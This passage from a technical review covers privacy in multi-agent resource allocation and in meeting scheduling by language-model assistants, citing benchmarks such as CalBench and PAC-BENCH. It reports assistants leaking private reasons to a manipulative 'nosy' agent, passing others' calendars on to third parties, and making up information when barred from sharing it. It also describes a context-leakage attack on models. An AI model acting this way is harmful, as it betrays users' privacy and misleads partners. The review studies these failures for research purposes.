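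*A Distributed Differentially Private Algorithm for Resource Allocation in Unboundedly Large Settings* (Danassis, Triastcyn and Faltings, 2022) presents PALMA, an algorithm for the simpler problem of matching each agent to one resource, such as a rider to a taxi. Each agent tries to claim a taxi, and if another agent claims the same one, each backs off with some probability and looks for a free one. The agents exchange no messages and only observe which taxis others have taken. If each agent is interested in a limited number of resources, the running time doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so the method could serve a whole city.

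Danassis and colleagues argue that ordinary local differential privacy can't work at this scale. To look like any other rider, someone in Manhattan would sometimes have to take a taxi in Brooklyn, and in a large city the result would be as bad as a random matching. PALMA therefore divides the map into squares and protects a rider's location only within a square, so an observer may learn which square a rider is in, but not where in it.

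The noise works much like Ann's answer about Tuesday. When choosing a taxi, an agent follows its own preferences with a probability of 20 per cent, and otherwise follows the publicly known preferences of an imaginary rider at the centre of the square. It tracks its privacy loss, and once the next step might exceed its limit, it follows only the imaginary rider's preferences.

Danassis and colleagues tested PALMA on real taxi requests in Manhattan, in four half-minute batches of 17 to 174 riders, with ε of at most 1 and δ = 0.00001. The total value to the riders was 14 per cent below that of the best possible matching with squares of 1 km, and 32 per cent below it with squares of 4 km, which are wider than Manhattan. A random matching was 49 per cent below the best. By the measure used in the P-Gibbs workshop paper, PALMA closed 72 per cent of the gap between a random matching and the best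 possible one with the small squares, and 36 per cent with the large ones.

PALMA can also enforce the hard constraint that no two riders get the same taxi, because the agents can see which taxis are free. In a general DCOP, an agent can't tell whether its choice breaks a hard constraint without learning something about its neighbours' choices.

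## Language-model assistants scheduling meetings

In all the algorithms described so far, agents send messages in a fixed format, so a designer can work out in advance what each message could reveal. Assistants built on language models can arrange a meeting by writing to each other in ordinary English. They need no agreed protocol, but they can reveal anything they know, including why their user is busy.

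Zou and colleagues built CalBench to test how well language-model assistants schedule meetings and how much private information they leak. In each of its 90 tasks, five agents have private calendars with 16 slots and must schedule five meetings, one after another. Three of the agents attend each meeting. A slot may be free, hold an entry that the agent can move at a cost, or hold a blocked entry that cannot be moved. In half of the tasks every move costs the same, and in the other half a move costs 1, 10 or 100. An exact solver that sees all the calendars finds the lowest possible total cost, and the excess cost is the amount by which the agents' total exceeds it.

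For each meeting, the three participants exchange private messages for up to 15 turns. They can also ask the other two agents to move something. Each participant then enters the meeting in its own calendar, and the meeting counts only if all three chose the same slot.

### Three protocols without a language model

For comparison, Zou and colleagues ran three scripted protocols on the same calendars. Suppose Ann is arranging a meeting with Ben and Cho, and these are the costs of freeing each slot:

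| Slot | Ann | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | blocked | 0 |

In IMAP (Incremental Multi-Agent Planning), Ben and Cho send Ann their full columns. She adds them up and picks slot 2, at a total cost of 12. She now knows all their costs.

In SD-MAP, which builds on a 2004 protocol by Modi and Veloso, Ann proposes one slot at a time and the others only accept or refuse. They accept any slot they could free, however large the penalty. Ann proposes slot 1, and Ben and Cho both accept, though Ben incurs a penalty of 100. Ann learns only that they can both make slot 1.

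DSM, which follows a 2021 mechanism by Farhadi and Jennings, lets Ann offer several slots at once. Ben and Cho rate each from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free). Low ratings cost them points, which discourages them from exaggerating. Ann offers the number of slots L that maximises

U(L) = p · (v + w) − θ · c · L − β · (1 − p),

where p is her estimate of the chance that at least one offered slot suits everyone, v is how well the slots suit her, w is a bonus for reaching agreement and β is a penalty for needing another round. Each slot she offers reveals something about her calendar, and θ · c is the price she puts on that.

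DSM-Welfare sets θ to 0 and offers up to 12 slots. DSM-Private sets θ to 10 and offers at most two. In the example, the private version would offer at most slots 1 and 3, which suit Ann best, and the meeting would end up in slot 1. If she offered all three, the ratings would favour slot 2.

The table shows average results for the varied-cost tasks in an early set of runs, which had 72 tasks in total and costs of up to 1,000 per move. All five agents in a game used the same model. Privacy loss is the slot-by-slot version of VPS described earlier.

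| Method | Privacy loss | Excess cost | Meetings placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | 4.25 | 20 | 100% |
| DSM-Welfare | 4.9 to 5.3 | 168 | 100% |
| DSM-Private | 0.47 | 2,495 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.37 | 13 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.38 | 21 | 99% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.20 | 45 | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.52 | 80 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.56 | 122 | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.24 | 624 | 94% |
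| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.99 | 1,159 | 97% |

SD-MAP had the highest excess cost, 4,558, because an accepted slot may be free or may cost 1,000.

The models seem to offer a better trade-off than the scripted protocols, but the privacy figures are not comparable. A program can determine exactly what a fixed-format message reveals, but for the models it searched the text for mentions of slots and missed anything phrased unusually. The measure also records only whether a slot is possible, so IMAP gets no penalty for revealing that slot 1 has a cost of 100 for Ben rather than 0.

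Gemini 3.1 Pro's excess cost is lower than IMAP's, which may be because the language models can reschedule earlier meetings. IMAP finds the lowest-cost slot for the current meeting but never moves an earlier one.

### "Difficult" and "100"

The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini comes largely from how they described their costs. Gemini often gave exact numbers (it sent 712 of the 797 messages that did so), which let its partners see which concessions had low costs. GPT-5.4 Mini called moves "difficult" whether they cost 1 or 1,000, so its partners, as in SD-MAP, could not tell a small inconvenience from a large one. In one game its team's solution cost 4,200 where the optimum was 6.

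Zou and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Gemini was allowed to state its costs as numbers. They say agents may discuss costs in the game, but when they audit the messages, they count stating a number as a violation of the agents' instructions.

Across these games, higher privacy loss was only loosely associated with lower excess cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest privacy loss of the seven models, but its excess cost was over nine times Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

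The later runs, on the full 90 tasks, put different models in the same team and measured leaks differently, in slot-equivalents (one slot-equivalent is a complete change of mind about one slot). Three of the results for varied costs show how little a model's disclosure predicts its schedule:

| Model | Leakage (slot-equivalents) | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.60 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.27 | 0.38 |
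| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.49 | 0.24 |

Llama leaked less than a quarter as much as DeepSeek and had a lower excess cost. But each score is for one player in a five-player game, and a model that reveals little can benefit from partners that reveal a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Mini played in all 270 games, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek each joined them for 90, so Llama and DeepSeek never played in the same game.

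Llama's low cost is probably also partly due to meetings it never placed. It placed all its meetings in only 43 of its 90 games, and in those its excess cost was 1.62 per meeting, with both cost settings combined. DeepSeek placed all its meetings in 62 games, with an excess cost of 0.27 per meeting. By these measures, DeepSeek scheduled best of the three models, although it also leaked the most.

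The agent that spoke first in a meeting leaked 4.71 slot-equivalents on average, compared with 3.78 for the others, because it had to propose or rule out slots before anyone else had revealed anything. It did not get better slots in return.

### Asking the models what they learned

In the mixed-team runs, Zou and colleagues asked every agent after each round how its beliefs had changed about every slot of every other agent, instead of extracting leaks from the text as before. The answers ranged from −3 (much less likely to be occupied) to 3 (much more likely). A change of 3 in either direction counted as one slot-equivalent if it moved towards the truth and as nothing if it moved away. They then subtracted five slot-equivalents per agent per game, since nobody can arrange five meetings without revealing something. The agents didn't see these questions later, so answering them didn't affect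 the game.

The researchers treat the result as a lower bound, because an agent may fail to notice or report something revealed in the messages it received. To check, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro act as an outside judge, reading the messages each agent had received and answering the same questions. Over 90 games, the judge found 4,490 slot-equivalents of leakage, while the agents reported 1,752. After the subtraction, the judge's figure was 2,552 and the agents' was 1,491.

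The measured leak may not be a lower bound, however. Only 53 per cent of the agents' reported changes in belief went towards the truth, compared with 59 per cent of the judge's. Changes in the wrong direction count as zero instead of cancelling the right ones, so an agent that changed its beliefs at random would still seem to have learned something. Some of the wrong changes probably come from the question itself. If Ann offers a slot that holds an entry she can move, Ben may conclude that the slot is free. His false belief counts as no leak, although he has learned that she is flexible then.

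The two sources also differed on where the leaks were. When both reported a change for the same slot, they agreed on its direction 64 per cent of the time. The totals are better evidence that the models leak than of how much they leak.

### The reason a slot is taken

The discussion so far concerns availability and cost, which agents must partly reveal to schedule at all. A calendar entry also shows what the event is, such as a medical appointment or a job interview, which no one needs to know to find a common slot. The scripted protocols can't leak this information because their messages have no place for it.

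The models rarely leaked private details. Zou and colleagues searched 36,858 messages from the same-model games for 27 revealing keywords and found 35 leaks, about one in a thousand messages. In a separate test, they replaced one agent with a "nosy" one that kept asking why a slot was unavailable, often claiming that it needed the answer to avoid a deadlock. Over 216 games, the other agents revealed private details 22 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 12 of 5,282 messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10 of 4,346. One agent refused to share details but then mentioned an "external journalist". Others disclosed preparations for a bankruptcy filing or a legal settlement.

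Thirteen of the 22 leaks came from games with varied costs, and nine of those were highly sensitive, compared with three of the nine leaks in uniform games. The numbers are small, but a plausible explanation is that an agent is more likely to reveal what is in a slot when it has to justify the slot's high cost.

Agents passed on other people's availability far more often than their reasons. In 6,971 messages, or 19 per cent, an agent told a third party about someone else's calendar, for example that "Agent 0 is free at slots 8 and 14". Agent 0 may have been willing to tell the sender that, but not the recipient. In DCOP terms, the agents sending these messages were breaking constraint privacy.

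A keyword search also can't find reasons that follow from the pattern of someone's answers. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MNC* that deleting words such as "medical" doesn't help if the remaining schedule gives the reason away. If Ann is never available on the afternoon when a particular clinic is open, her colleagues may guess that she goes there. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler leak, in which a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context but can still leak it through the rest of what it writes. An attacker who has studied the model once can use this against all its users. To prevent it, a model's output would have to be about equally likely whatever the secret is, much as in differential privacy, and nobody knows how to train a model to do that for secrets in ordinary language. The attack assumes that the attacker knows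 which model the victim uses and can query it freely.

### What privacy instructions do

Most assistants protect private information because their instructions tell them to. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-BENCH*, tested how that affects the work. In each of 100 scenarios, two assistants with different owners had up to 20 turns to complete a joint task, such as agreeing on a schedule or writing a document. Each had private notes and a rule about what it must not disclose. Another language model judged the results, and its ratings closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the pair succeeded, by the model that started the conversation and averaged over four partners:

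| Starting model | Task completed, no privacy rules | Task completed, with rules | Rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0 | 41.3 | 71.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 18.5 |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy constraints substantially degrade collaboration. Their results clearly support this for the two stronger starting models, but the two weaker ones completed more tasks with the constraints than without them. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, all four models did worse with the constraints, by 3 to 8 points.

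When the researchers removed the instructions, the share of scenarios in which the agents kept the rules fell by 14 percentage points. Asking the models to reason about privacy step by step made almost no difference. Even with the instructions, more than a quarter of the conversations broke a rule, and about 75 per cent of the worst violations happened within an agent's first three turns.

The researchers also examined 100 failed tasks. In 35, an agent masked so much that its partner couldn't use what remained. In 41, an agent that wasn't allowed to give the real information made something up. An assistant arranging a meeting could similarly avoid revealing its user's calendar by proposing a time the user can't make. Cryptographic protocols such as P-DSA hide the same information without changing the answer.

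Models were worst at following rules against repeating an exact value. They scored 0.25 to 0.37 out of 1 for privacy on these rules, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 on rules against revealing part of the data. Exact values also made the difference between good and bad schedules in CalBench.

### Newer models

Both tests used models that newer ones have since replaced. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on versions of the 90 CalBench tasks. The model read an account in which five agents shared their calendars and some of them later heard of a change. It then had to place all five meetings at the lowest cost, given what one of the agents knew. The model did not have to negotiate or protect anyone's privacy.

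Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what every agent knew in all the cases that Yin and colleagues compared, but found a lowest-cost plan in only 69 per cent of them. GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 81 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every case. When the researchers told the models what the agent knew, Claude's score rose to 77 per cent and GPT's stayed at about 80 per cent.

An assistant can know all the calendars and still miss the best schedule, so some of the excess cost in CalBench may come from poor planning, which more disclosure would not fix. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* found a related weakness in assistants that handle meeting requests for a user. They complete most tasks but accept worse slots than they could have got.

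### Replacing free text

One remedy is to let the models reason freely but restrict what they can send. In the scheme by Xu and colleagues, the application defines a few possible messages for each purpose, and a separate program picks the least revealing one that suffices for the task. In scheduling, the coordinator might receive only whether a slot is feasible and which slot was chosen. Each message carries limits on who may receive it, how long it lasts and whether anyone may store it or pass it on, which would stop the gossip seen in CalBench. But the same trusted program must control all the channels, which is easier inside one company than between assistants that belong to different people.

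Others use cryptography. *Protocol Agent* (2026) tests whether models can recognise an everyday situation that calls for a cryptographic protocol, propose one to the other side and carry it out. In *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a program outside the model encrypts each record it fetches so that only people with the right role can read it, which means privacy doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If an assistant confuses two employees called Aron and Aaron and sends a manager the wrong salary, the manager can't decrypt it. In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84 per cent, and no private data leaked in any.

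By default, this approach lets people read a result only if they are allowed to see all the inputs used to compute it. A meeting time depends on Ann's, Ben's and Cho's calendars, and none of them is allowed to see all three, so none could read the time. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for approved programs that release only a specific result, and a scheduler would have to be one of these programs.

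Schneier on Security's *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025) instead proposes making a language model the trusted party for problems too large or complex for cryptography. The model would run in a closed environment that limits what goes in and out, and would keep no memory afterwards. For scheduling meetings, this is a central solver again, and everyone has to trust whoever runs the environment.

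Scheduling one meeting is a small enough problem for cryptography, though. The assistants could run IMAP on secret shares, with every participant splitting each of its 16 costs among all five agents. Nearly all the work would be the 15 comparisons needed to find the cheapest slot. Kogan and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds for each minimum with five mediators, so the comparisons would take about 70 milliseconds on a local network. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per round of messages, they would take about five seconds. The assistants would choose the same slot as under ordinary IMAP, but any two agents who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the others' costs beyond what the chosen slot reveals.

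The language model would still have to turn a calendar into 16 numbers. If it gives a specialist appointment that took months to get the same cost as a trip to the library, the protocol will minimise a total that doesn't reflect the user's preferences.
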